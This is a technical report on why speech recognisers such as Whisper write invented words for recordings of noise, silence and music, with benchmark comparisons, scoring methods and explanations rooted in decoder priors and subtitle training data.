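# Non-speech sound in speech recognition: why recognisers turn noise into words, and how such input is detected and rejected

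## What should a speech recogniser do with sound that is not speech?

A speech recogniser converts recorded speech into written words for uses such as dictation, video captions, voice assistants and meeting transcripts. The recordings it receives also contain sound with no words in it, such as traffic, machinery, animals or the hum of an empty room. The correct transcript for this non-speech audio is empty, but many recognisers return text anyway. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports tests of Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released openly in 2022, on public collections of everyday sounds. Whisper transcribed a clip of a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog", a car horn as "the train is coming up", and a rooster as "i'm the best".

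The transcript of the bark is at least about a dog, but the recogniser turned the car horn into an ordinary English sentence. Someone with only the transcript cannot tell that sentence from a real remark.

Older devices had the same weakness. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes Radio Rex, a celluloid toy dog from the 1920s that moved when sound energy at 500 Hz released its spring. The vowel in "Rex" has energy near that frequency, so the dog seemed to come when called. Any other noise with enough energy at 500 Hz would presumably have released the spring too. Nuance's *Dictation guidelines* warn users that the dictation program Dragon "hears and transcribes everything", and the first example they list is a barking dog.

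### How a recogniser chooses words

A digital recording is a series of measurements of air pressure, 16,000 per second in Whisper's case. Recognisers usually convert it first into a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. Whisper, introduced by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, divides the sound into 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart. For each window it computes the logarithm of the energy in 80 frequency bands, spaced on the mel scale, which approximates human pitch perception. Whisper processes 30 seconds at a time, so its input is a grid of 3,000 windows with 80 numbers each, whether the sound is a sentence or a bark.

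Let X stand for the frames and W for a candidate sequence of words. The recogniser looks for the candidate with the highest probability given the sound:

Ŵ = argmax P(W | X)

Here "argmax" means the W for which the expression is largest. Classical systems rewrite the probability with Bayes' rule as P(X | W) P(W) / P(X). The denominator is the same for every W, so it cannot change which candidate wins, and it drops out:

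Ŵ = argmax P(X | W) P(W)

The factor P(X | W), the acoustic model, is the probability of these frames if somebody said W. The factor P(W), the language model, is the probability of W before any sound comes in. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) surveys the newer systems, which train a single neural network to estimate P(W | X) directly.

In either form, the rule only compares candidates with one another, so it always selects one, even if they all fit badly. The discarded term P(X) measured how unusual the sound was. A 1952 Bell Labs machine, which Jurafsky and Martin also describe, stored ten patterns, one per spoken digit, and chose the pattern that correlated best with the input. That rule alone would classify a cough as a digit, because digits are the only available answers.

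Suppose a recogniser can output only "yes" or "no", with equal prior probability, and its acoustic model gives a bark a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ under "yes" and 10⁻⁴³ under "no". Because "yes" fits the bark a thousand times better, its probability given the sound is 99.9%. Now add an empty transcript as a third candidate, with a model that covers noises and gives the bark a probability of 10⁻³⁰. The empty transcript wins, and would still win if its prior probability were a million times lower than that of "yes". A recogniser therefore needs an empty transcript among its candidates, with a probability estimate good enough to beat the words when nobody is speaking.

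### Four designs and their ways of returning nothing

Hidden Markov models came into speech recognition around 1972 and dominated it by the 1990s. Such a model represents a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each speech sound or part of one, and each state has its own probability distribution over frames. The path through the chain can stay in a state for several frames, so the model accommodates both slow and fast speakers. The probabilities along the path yield P(X | W). To allow for input that contains none of the words, the recogniser has another model alongside the word models. This is either a chain for silence or a filler model, which represents anything else and is scored against the word models.

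Connectionist temporal classification, or CTC, is a method for neural networks that labels every frame with either a letter (or a piece of a word) or a blank, which means "no new letter here". A fixed rule then merges neighbouring copies of a letter and deletes the blanks. In an example from Prabhavalkar and colleagues, ten frames labelled s – – e e – e e – – become "see", because the blank in the middle stops the two e's from merging. The transcript is empty only if every frame is labelled blank. CTC chooses each label without regard to the others. A transducer adds a second network that considers the letters already written. For each frame it outputs zero or more letters and then a blank, so a silent clip should yield only blanks.

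Encoder-decoder recognisers, Whisper among them, do not label frames. The encoder turns the whole spectrogram into a series of internal vectors. The decoder then writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one, and the probability of the transcript is a product:

P(W | X) = P(w₁ | X) × P(w₂ | w₁, X) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂, X) × …

Whisper's decoder, which Radford and colleagues call an "audio-conditional language model", predicts each new token from the sound and the text so far. They trained the same decoder to output a special token when a segment contains no speech. Whisper's software uses the probability of that token, called the no-speech probability, to decide whether to discard a segment.

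The newest of the four designs connects an audio encoder to a large language model already trained on written text. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (Qwen-Audio ASR Team, 2026) describes a current example from Alibaba. A small adapter network converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the transcript. An auxiliary CTC decoder supplies a rough first version. One stage of training penalises invented text in proportion to its length.

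More general models of this type answer free questions about a recording, so they can also say in a sentence that it contains no speech. *HalluAudio* (2026), a benchmark for such models, pairs a recording that has no intelligible speech with the question of what the speaker says. Step-Audio-2-Mini correctly answered that there was white noise. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, answered "She asked if I had seen the movie."

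### Input outside the training data

Machine-learning researchers call an input out-of-distribution when the model's training data contained few or no examples of its kind. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked the general question of whether one can predict if a test example comes from a different distribution than the training data.

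When sound is unlike a speech recogniser's training data, the right output depends on what the recording contains. If it contains no speech, the transcript should be empty. If someone speaks words the recogniser does not have, such as a surname given to a system built for digits or Finnish spoken to an English recogniser, an empty transcript would be misleading, and a mark for unknown words is more useful. Ordinary speech in heavy noise, such as an instruction shouted across a workshop, can also be far from the training data, but the recogniser should still transcribe the words.

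From here on, this report is mainly about sound without speech. The other two cases matter because they limit the remedies. Engineers first developed rejection largely for words outside a small vocabulary, and a crude noise filter is most likely to throw away speech when it is mixed with noise.

Whether non-speech audio is out-of-distribution depends on what the model was trained on. Training only on audiobooks exposes a recogniser to almost none of it. Radford and colleagues kept segments without speech in Whisper's training data, at a reduced rate, so the model's training covered non-speech audio as a category, even if not every particular sound.

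### Invented, misheard and repeated words

In speech recognition, a hallucination is transcribed text with no basis in the sound. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) says that the field has no agreed definition. It uses the one from *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024), which requires the text to be fluent and coherent as well as disconnected from the input.

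Frieske and Shi contrast hallucination with two other errors. A mishearing stays close to the sound, as when their recogniser turned "millimeter roughly" into "miller made her roughly". A loop, which they call an oscillation, repeats a word or phrase more often than it was spoken. For example, "indeed ah" came out as "a ay indeed" followed by a long run of "ay". Their example of a hallucination begins with a sentence about a Captain Lake who did not look like a London dandy. The output was several lines of readable dialogue between an Annabel and an Aunt Rachel, unrelated to the recording.

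When nobody speaks, no word can be a mishearing of another word, and the categories of error overlap. For example, "Dog, dog, dog, dog" is both a loop and a hallucination. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) also obtained borderline outputs from Whisper, such as markers for applause and imitations of animal noises, which a captioner for deaf viewers might write on purpose. Most studies still count these as errors because the task is to write down spoken words. That rule is easy to apply, but it counts a harmless "woof" the same as a made-up sentence.

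### How to score an empty transcript

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). It aligns the output with a correct transcript and counts the words substituted, deleted and inserted:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words really spoken

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a 13-word telephone utterance transcribed with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, for a word error rate of 10/13, or 76.9%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. If a speaker says "yes" and the recogniser writes "thank you for watching", one substitution and three insertions over one spoken word make 400%. If the speaker says nothing, the rate is undefined because the denominator is zero. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the related insertion rate in *Calm-Whisper*.

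Pooling silent clips with spoken ones avoids the division by zero but hides how often the recogniser fails on silence. If a recogniser makes 500 errors on a test set of 10,000 spoken words, its WER is 5%. If 100 silent clips are added and it transcribes each one as "so", the pooled WER rises only to 6%, even though it failed on every silent clip.

Even on real speech, word error rate (WER) does not separate invented text from misheard text. Frieske and Shi trained recognisers on audiobook recordings, and for some they added data in which the transcripts did not match the audio. One of the recognisers trained with mismatched data had a lower WER on the easier test set (6.99%) than the one trained only on clean data (7.27%).

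Studies of non-speech audio therefore count clips. The hallucination rate is the share of non-speech clips for which the recogniser outputs text, but studies differ on what counts:

- Wang and colleagues count any transcript longer than zero characters.
- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala count whatever text remains after Whisper's own filter has discarded the clips with a high no-speech probability.
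- Aparin and colleagues do not look at the text. They count a clip if Whisper's no-speech probability is low enough, or its average confidence in the tokens high enough, for the clip to pass its filter.

These differences are probably one reason published rates for the same Whisper version on the same collection range from 76% to almost 100%. Text clean-up before scoring also affects the rates. Common clean-up rules delete anything in square brackets, which would turn "[applause]" into an empty transcript that is scored as correct.

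The hallucination rate should be reported with the false rejection rate, the share of speech clips that the system wrongly discards as non-speech, because a recogniser that never outputs anything has a hallucination rate of zero. Suppose a test has 200 noise clips and 1,000 speech clips. A recogniser that writes text for 80 of the noise clips and discards 5 of the speech clips has a hallucination rate of 40% and a false rejection rate of 0.5%. With a strict filter, it writes text for 10 noise clips and discards 60 speech clips, so the hallucination rate falls to 5% and the false rejection rate rises to 6%.

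The better setting depends on the recordings. In a call centre where 500 of 10,000 daily clips contain no speech, the filter cuts invented transcripts from 200 to 25 but raises lost utterances from about 48 to 570. Neither rate counts clips missing only half a sentence, so WER on real speech is still needed as a third measure.

Both rates depend on a threshold, the score above which the system declares a clip to be non-speech. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it as the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Suppose a detector gives three noise clips the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and three speech clips 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The noise clip scores higher in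 eight of the nine possible pairs of noise and speech clips, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 would let one noise clip through and reject no speech, while a threshold of 0.25 would reject all the noise and one speech clip. A high AUROC means that good thresholds exist, but it can't be used to find them or to tell whether they would be the same for another kind of recording.

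### The sound collections

A handful of public collections supply most of the test material:

- ESC-50 has 2,000 clips of environmental sounds.
- UrbanSound8K has 8,732 clips of up to four seconds in ten classes of city noise, among them air conditioners and street music.
- FSD50K is a large collection of sound events with human labels; Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala kept 8,621 clips after removing those with speech, voices or music.
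- AudioSet has more than two million ten-second clips from YouTube in 527 classes, including speech, which researchers have to filter out.
- MUSAN combines music, speech and noise; Aparin and colleagues use its 930 noise recordings.
- LibriSpeech has over 1,000 hours of English audiobook readings with transcripts, and its two usual test sets, "clean" and "other", hold 2,620 and 2,939 utterances.

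The labels do not guarantee that a recording contains no human voices. Street music can include singing, and a recogniser that transcribes the sung words has not invented them.

LibriSpeech is the usual test of whether a remedy also rejects real speech, but it consists of audiobooks read by volunteers, mostly in quiet surroundings. Mumbled speech from the far end of a room is much easier to mistake for noise, so a low false rejection rate on LibriSpeech may not carry over to it.

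## What do recognisers write when nobody is speaking?

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The model produced text for 121,378 of them (40.3%), not counting transcripts that consisted only of punctuation or other symbols. Of those 121,378 transcripts, 9.1% contained a loop of repeated text.

About 84% of the recordings were ten-second AudioSet clips. The rest came from FSD50K, UrbanSound8K and MUSAN, except for 9,301 files of silence and artificial hiss, 0.1 to 30 seconds long, that the researchers generated. They used the collections' labels to remove anything that might contain speech, singing or other human voices. They also removed all music, because the labels did not reliably distinguish instrumental pieces from songs. A few mislabelled files with real speech may have remained. The researchers set Whisper's language to English and its temperature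 to zero, which removed chance from its choice of tokens, so the same file always produced the same text.

### A small stock of phrases

Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of the invented transcripts, and the ten most common made up half:

| Transcript | Share of invented transcripts |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.8% |
| thanks for watching | 10.3% |
| so | 3.8% |
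| thank you for watching | 2.6% |
| the | 2.5% |
| you | 2.2% |
| oh | 1.8% |
| okay | 0.9% |
| i'm sorry | 0.8% |
| oh my god | 0.7% |

Whisper wrote "thank you" for roughly 30,000 files, a tenth of the collection. It produced 41,231 different texts, but the 1,270 that appeared more than once account for two thirds of the invented transcripts.

A reader could easily mistake some of the longer texts further down the list for real speech. "I'm not sure what I'm doing here" appeared about 650 times, and a subtitle credit to the Amara.org community, a group of volunteer captioners, appeared about 560 times. Some files produced "hello everyone welcome to my channel", and one of the rarer texts was an obscene threat.

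The most common phrase depends on the recordings. Wang and colleagues tested large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of city noise clips that last at most four seconds, and found that it transcribed 55.2% of them as "so". Only 8.5% of the invented transcripts for these clips were longer than five tokens.

Other languages have their own stock phrases. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) merged four public lists into a collection of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages. The collection includes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching".

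### Does the text reflect the sound?

Some invented transcripts reflect the sound in the recording. "Woof" and "meow" imitate an animal, and "dog, dog, dog, dog" names the source of the sound. In other examples from Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, the text has nothing to do with the sound. Whisper transcribed a jackhammer as "thank you", an idling engine as "so" and frying food as "you". The rooster transcribed as "i'm the best" is another example. The car horn transcribed as "the train is coming up" is harder to classify, since trains have horns too.

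Barański and colleagues did not sort all their transcripts in this way, but the ten most common phrases make up half of the output, and none of them names or imitates a sound. "Meow" accounts for 0.48%, or about 580 files. Most of Whisper's invented text is therefore probably unrelated to the recorded sound.

The type of sound also has only a modest effect on how often Whisper writes something. For this comparison, the researchers used 8,272 clips from AudioSet's evaluation set, all ten seconds long:

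| Type of sound | Clips | Clips with text | Share of those with loops | Share of those among the 30 most common phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, without voices | 90 | 36.7% | 12.1% | 57.6% |
| Animals | 1,114 | 40.2% | 21.0% | 31.7% |
| Things | 4,171 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 29.8% |
| Ambiguous source | 1,642 | 48.9% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Environment and background | 561 | 31.4% | 10.8% | 43.8% |
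| Nature | 694 | 44.2% | 11.4% | 20.2% |

The gap between background sounds (31.4%) and sounds of ambiguous source (48.9%) is too large to be due to chance with this many clips. Still, every type of sound triggers text for some clips but not all.

Loops are more common for animal sounds (21.0%) than for the other types (10% to 12%). Barański and colleagues link this to words such as "bark" and "woof". If a dog barks four times, a transcript with four woofs follows the recording fairly closely, so some of the extra loops are probably not runaway repetition.

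The stock phrases are less dominant here than in the full collection. The thirty most common phrases made up less than half of the invented text in every category except the small human one.

### The length of the clip

The same researchers took 200 of their recordings and either cut them or joined them with others to make clips of set lengths. Whisper's hallucination rate was high for very short clips, fell at ten seconds and rose again towards thirty:

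| Length | Clips with text | Share of those with loops | Share of those among the 30 most common phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 18.5% | 76.7% |
| 1 s | 52.1% | 0.7% | 84.2% |
| 10 s | 11.6% | 3.4% | 47.1% |
| 20 s | 27.4% | 4.8% | 47.5% |
| 30 s | 62.3% | 9.6% | 84.6% |

For both one-second and thirty-second clips, about 84% of the invented text came from the thirty most common phrases. When a recording's length was changed, only 18% to 31% of the invented transcripts matched what Whisper had written for the original, so the type of sound does not determine the text by itself.

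The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. The 200 recordings were not a typical sample, since at their original lengths they produced text 70.5% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the full collection. Whisper also wrote text for about 41% of the ten-second AudioSet clips in the comparison of sound types, compared with 11.6% of the ten-second clips in this experiment. Joining recordings also adds abrupt changes that a natural thirty-second recording would not have. The experiment is good evidence that length affects how often Whisper writes text, but not that ten-second clips rarely produce it.

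### Noise or silence around real speech

Everyday recordings usually contain both speech and pauses. To imitate this, Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken clips, averaging about ten seconds, that Whisper transcribed correctly. They added non-speech recordings of 1, 10, 20 or 30 seconds before the speech, after it, or on both sides. In a second version, noise also ran underneath the speech. The combinations came to 416,000 files.

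These files contain real words, so the researchers could no longer treat all text as invented. They counted a file only if its transcript contained a loop or a phrase from a list of known inventions:

| Length of added sound | Noise only around the speech | Noise also under the speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 s | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 10 s | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| 20 s | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 s | 44.5% | 46.1% |

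The rate depended heavily on the length of the added noise, but noise under the speech made little difference. The rate rose noticeably once a file was longer than 30 seconds, the most sound Whisper processes at once. For longer files, its software applies extra rules to move from one stretch to the next, and the researchers suspect that these rules contribute to the problem.

The true rates are probably higher, because the list leaves out phrases that are common in ordinary English, such as "thank you", to avoid flagging real speech. A transcript with an invented "thank you" at the end therefore counted as correct unless it also contained a loop or a listed phrase.

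In a further 960 files, silence replaced the added noise. Whisper still produced a loop or a listed phrase in 17.1% of them, against 21.1% with noise. The kind of error was different, though. With silence, 67.5% of the detected cases involved a listed phrase and 34.1% a loop. With noise, 21.6% involved a listed phrase and 80.3% a loop. (Some transcripts had both.)

Whisper handled all 80 spoken clips correctly on their own and added too many words only when non-speech audio surrounded them. A test on isolated noise clips would miss most of these errors.

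### Room tone, music and the recordings that hide the problem

Zolkepli measured three OpenAI versions of Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech. The "silence" clips contained room tone, the faint background noise of a quiet room, at six levels and seven lengths. The music came from the Free Music Archive, and the other sounds were FSD50K clips whose labels show they contain no voices. Turbo is a faster version of large-v3, with four decoder layers instead of 32.

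| Recordings | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other non-speech sound | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

These percentages count only transcripts that contain words. If a single full stop counted as output, all three versions would score 100% on all three kinds of recording, because they never returned an empty transcript.

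The figures for room tone are rough, because each of the 42 clips accounts for 2.4 percentage points. Some of the music may include singing, since the archive's labels do not show whether a track has vocals. The figures for the 1,168 other sounds are the most reliable of the three.

Zolkepli also searched existing speech collections for recordings on which large-v3 fails. A clip qualified if the transcript repeated a token at least six times in a row, or if Whisper wrote words where a voice activity detector (VAD) found no speech. The search covered 8,000 clips from each collection:

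| Collection | Contents | Clips kept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube sound, not cut to speech | 4,376 | 54.70% |
| AMI | Meetings recorded from a distance | 235 | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to speech | 33 | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Company conference calls | 31 | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, "dirty" part | Clean sound with unreliable transcripts | 9 | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 4 | 0.05% |
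| People's Speech, "clean" part | Read speech | 1 | 0.01% |

AudioSet and GigaSpeech both draw on YouTube, but the share of failures is more than a hundred times higher in AudioSet. GigaSpeech contains only the parts of its recordings where somebody is talking, which leaves out most of the sound that Whisper would turn into invented text. A developer who trains on such a collection, or tests only on it, will see very little of the problem.

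The percentages are shares of all clips, with or without speech, so the 0.41% for podcasts is not the rate at which Whisper invents text during silent passages.

The detector found no speech in 4,421 of the real recordings from this search and other sources. All three versions of Whisper wrote words for practically every one of these clips. This was almost inevitable for large-v3, since most of the clips were chosen because it had failed on them. The results for the other two versions are more informative, since the clips were not chosen for those versions' failures. The output exactly matched an entry in the list of 40,891 phrases for 53.6% of the clips with large-v3 and 72.1% with turbo.

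### Other recognisers

Other recognisers besides Whisper also do this, but the design of the system makes a large difference. *The Null Token Knows* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev et al., 2026) tested fifteen speech recognisers on the same 630 clips without speech.

 A clip counted if the transcript still contained a letter after the removal of sound labels, punctuation and digits. These are eight of the fifteen:

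| Recogniser | Design | Silence | Room tone | Noise | Sound events | City sounds | Music | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium | Encoder-decoder | 0% | 0% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 86.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Encoder-decoder | 25% | 25% | 88% | 60% | 97% | 97% | 77.0% |
| Canary-1B | Encoder-decoder | 100% | 100% | 74% | 89% | 97% | 19% | 77.5% |
| HuBERT-large | CTC | 0% | 0% | 75% | 82% | 35% | 100% | 61.4% |
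| wav2vec2-large | CTC | 0% | 0% | 19% | 23% | 4% | 21% | 14.4% |
| Conformer-CTC | CTC | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% | 7% | 13% | 11.1% |
| Emformer | Transducer | 0% | 0% | 21% | 23% | 5% | 83% | 24.8% |
| Conformer transducer | Transducer | 0% | 0% | 5% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 1.9% |

None of the CTC and transducer systems wrote anything for silence or room tone. When they produced text for other sounds, it was usually short fragments instead of fluent sentences. These designs do not guarantee a low rate of output on non-speech sound, since HuBERT-large wrote letters for every music clip.

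An encoder-decoder system can handle silence correctly and still fail on other non-speech sound, or the reverse. Whisper medium returned nothing for silence but wrote text for nearly every other clip. Canary-1B, a recogniser from NVIDIA, wrote text for silence but not for music. Larger models were not consistently better. Whisper tiny, the smallest version, wrote text for 94.9% of clips, and base, the next size up, did so for 99.7%.

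*Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), AssemblyAI's paper on its own transducer, Universal-1, tested recognisers on 200 noise clips from AudioSet and 200 from a second collection. Whisper large-v3 and Canary-1B produced text for at least 99.5% of the clips in each set, and Universal-1 for about 10%. Half of Whisper's outputs were three characters or fewer, and many were strings of repeated symbols. But 35% of its outputs for the AudioSet clips had ten characters or more, compared with 1.5% for Canary-1B, which mostly wrote short words such as "and".

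Recognisers built on large language models also invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech, reports a test on noise recordings in which Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files, and FunASR for 29.3%. The researchers compiled the noise set themselves, so these rates are not directly comparable with Whisper's on public collections.

Different systems often invent the same words. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark the invented text in seven recognisers' transcripts of company earnings calls. The recognisers were four versions of Whisper, two of Canary, and NVIDIA's Parakeet. All seven invented "you", "okay" and "thank you". On average, a system's ten most common invented phrases made up 55% of its inventions, ranging from 34% for one version of Canary to 83% for Parakeet. The clips contained speech,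 and the researchers chose them because the seven systems transcribed them differently, so the results show which phrases recur but not how often the systems turn noise into words.

General audio models, which answer questions about a recording, produce similar phrases. For the clip without intelligible speech in *HalluAudio*, MiMo-Audio-7B-Instruct answered that the speaker says "Thank you for watching!", and Phi-4-Multimodal gave "and subscribe for more videos!". GPT-4o-Audio-Preview wrote the beginning of a talk about university tuition costs.

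The wording of the request may matter for these models. HalluAudio asked what the speaker says, which implies that there is a speaker, and Gemini-2.5-Flash made up a sentence. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for describing audio, includes models' descriptions of two silent segments. Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly reported no speech in both. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B reported "I'm going to go ahead and do that" in one and "you" in the other. With so few clips, this is only weak evidence that the wording matters.

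### Why published rates for the same clips disagree

In four studies, the rates for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K run from 76% to 99.97%. Besides their different counting rules, two of the studies applied a filter based on Whisper's own scores:

| Study | What counts | Filter | large-v3 | small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Any remaining text | Discards clips with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% | 12.33% |
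| Aparin and colleagues | Any clip that passes the filter | Discards such clips only if confidence in the text is also low | 95.2% | 67.0% |
| Borodin and colleagues | At least one letter | None | 97% | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | At least one character | None mentioned | 99.97% | Not tested |

Whether punctuation counts as text explains little of the spread on these clips. Borodin and colleagues ignored punctuation and digits and still got 97%, so transcripts without letters could add at most about three percentage points. They used only 150 of the clips and left out children playing and street music because those may contain words. Punctuation matters much more on other recordings. In Zolkepli's test, counting it raises the rate from 89.9% to 100% on FSD50K sounds and from 61.9% to 100% on room tone.

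The choice of filter matters more. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded every clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6, which removed about 24% of the clips. Aparin and colleagues used the default rule in Whisper's software, which discards such a clip only if the average log-probability of its tokens is also below −1.0 (a typical probability of about 37% per token). That rule removed only about 5%. If both teams obtained the same scores, the default rule kept roughly four in five of the clips with a high no-speech probability because Whisper assigned its invented text a high enough probability.

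The result also depends on the cut-off. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that the rate for large-v3 on UrbanSound8K rose from 72.55% at a cut-off of 0.5 to 89.50% at 0.9.

These choices can reverse a comparison between models. With either filter, the small version of Whisper looks much safer than large-v3 on city noise, but without a filter it is slightly worse. A buyer relying on a single paper could therefore reach either conclusion.

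Differences in method probably also explain part of the gap on AudioSet, where the rate for large-v3 is 100% in AssemblyAI's paper and about 41% on the clips that Barański and colleagues sorted by sound type. AssemblyAI counted every non-blank response, including the strings of symbols that Barański and colleagues discarded. Barański's team also ran OpenAI's own software mostly on default settings, which would include the filter.

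The rate of 21.35% that Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report for large-v3 on FSD50K, at a cut-off of 0.6, may be a mistake. They give the same rate for the small model. For large-v3 they also report 21.43% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 40.16% at 0.7. Raising the cut-off discards fewer clips, so the rate at 0.6 should lie between those two values, but 21.35% is slightly below both. Aparin and colleagues, using the more lenient default rule and a different selection of FSD50K clips, found 73.6% to 75.0% for large-v3. The 21.35% is therefore a doubtful baseline for judging how much a remedy improves large-v3 on FSD50K.

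## Why does the system write words instead of nothing?

The decoder of a recogniser such as Whisper chooses each token based on both the sound and the text it has already written. When the sound does not favour any particular word, "the prior takes over", as Zolkepli puts it, and the decoder relies on the earlier text, writing what usually came next in its training transcripts.

This explains why the invented text is fluent and why a small number of phrases dominate it. But the hum of a fan is also good evidence that nobody is speaking, and a decoder that made full use of that evidence would end the transcript at once. Whisper often does not, probably because of its training data.

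### When the sound favours no word

Let h stand for the text written so far and w for a possible next token. Bayes' rule splits the probability of w into two factors:

P(w | h, X) = P(w | h) × P(X | h, w) / P(X | h)

The first factor, the text prior, is the probability that w follows h, ignoring the sound. The fraction measures how much better the sound fits if w comes next than it fits on average. Whisper's network outputs the left-hand side directly, without computing the two factors separately, but the split shows what the text and the sound each contribute.

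Suppose the text prior gives "thank" a probability of 0.35 as the first word and "yes" a probability of 0.01. If somebody clearly says "yes", the sound might fit "yes" a million times better than "thank", and "yes" wins by almost 30,000 to one. If the recording contains only a fan, the sound fits both words equally badly, so "thank" leads by 35 to one from the prior alone.

The end token, which closes the transcript, is also a candidate. An empty transcript fits fan noise far better than any word does, so the end token should get a very large fraction of the probability. Whisper often chooses a word instead, even though its decoder contains the information needed to avoid this. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) examined 400 non-speech samples, focusing on those that Whisper had turned into coherent words, and found that a simple linear rule applied to the decoder's activations could still separate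 speech from non-speech.

### How greedy decoding arrives at "thank you"

Here is a toy example with made-up probabilities for a recording of a fan. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never revises earlier choices.

| Step | Text so far | Most probable token | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | thank | 0.35 |
| 2 | thank | you | 0.90 |
| 3 | thank you | end token | 0.95 |

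At step 1, "thank" has a probability of 0.35 and the end token 0.30, while the remaining 0.35 is spread over many other first words. The system therefore picks "thank" by a small margin. After "thank", the word "you" is almost certain, and after "thank you", the end token is almost certain.

The transcript "thank you" has a probability of 0.35 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.299, slightly less than the 0.30 for an empty transcript, but greedy decoding had already ruled out the empty transcript at the first step. Beam search, which keeps several partial transcripts and compares them later, could have found it.

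The invented text also looks confident. The mean log-probability of its three tokens is

(ln 0.35 + ln 0.90 + ln 0.95) / 3 = (−1.05 − 0.11 − 0.05) / 3 ≈ −0.40

This corresponds to a typical probability of 67% per token, well above the cut-off in Whisper's software, which is a log-probability of −1.0 (about 37%). The empty transcript has only one token, with a log-probability of −1.20, so it would have a lower confidence score than the invented text.

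Longer stock phrases score even better. If a first token with a probability of 0.35 is followed by five tokens at 0.95 each, the mean log probability rises to −0.22. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token, which determines whether the system writes anything, and each predictable token after it reduces its weight in the mean.

Loops can arise in the same way. Suppose that after "ay ay ay" the decoder gives another "ay" a probability of 0.9 and the end token 0.1. Greedy decoding adds another "ay", which makes the text more repetitive, so it keeps adding "ay" until it reaches the length limit. Radford and colleagues found that Whisper loops more often with greedy decoding than with beam search.

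### Why the end token rarely comes first

For a training transcript of thirty tokens, the end token is correct for only one of the decoder's thirty-one predictions, the one after the last word. Whisper's training did little to teach the decoder to predict it first, because the format uses a separate no-speech token to mark a segment without speech.

In that format, the decoder outputs a token for the spoken language, then one for the task (transcription or translation), then the text and the end token. For a segment without speech, the no-speech token replaces the language token.

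Setting the language in advance, as Barański's team did, fills that position with a language token. The decoder then continues from a point that was normally followed by text in training. This is an inference from the published format, but it fits Zolkepli's finding that the three OpenAI versions never returned an empty transcript for a clip without speech. The no-speech probability is still available as a separate score, but it does not stop the decoder from writing.

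### Subtitles over music and applause

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the accompanying transcripts. Such transcripts do not always match what people say. A subtitle at the end of a video may thank the viewers or credit the captioner while only music plays, and "thank you" may stay on the screen during the applause after a talk. If training segments contain such mismatches, the model learns to give these words a higher probability when the audio contains music or applause.

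OpenAI has not released Whisper's training data, so outsiders cannot count how often the subtitles in it don't match the audio. The best evidence is the text Whisper invents, which sometimes includes a subtitle credit to the Amara.org community. People hardly ever read that credit aloud, so Whisper must have learned it from subtitles that accompanied some other sound.

Early versions of Whisper also invented names for speakers, which were plausible but almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues traced this to the training transcripts, many of which included the speaker's name even though thirty seconds of sound rarely reveal who is talking. They removed the behaviour by briefly training the models further on transcripts without speaker names. Training transcripts are also the likely source of "thanks for watching", but this is untested.

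The team filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those with no commas or all in capitals, and recordings whose language did not match the transcript. After training a first model, they inspected large sources with high error rates by hand and found many incomplete or badly aligned transcripts. Such filters would probably miss a careful, human-made subtitle file that ends with one "thanks for watching" over music.

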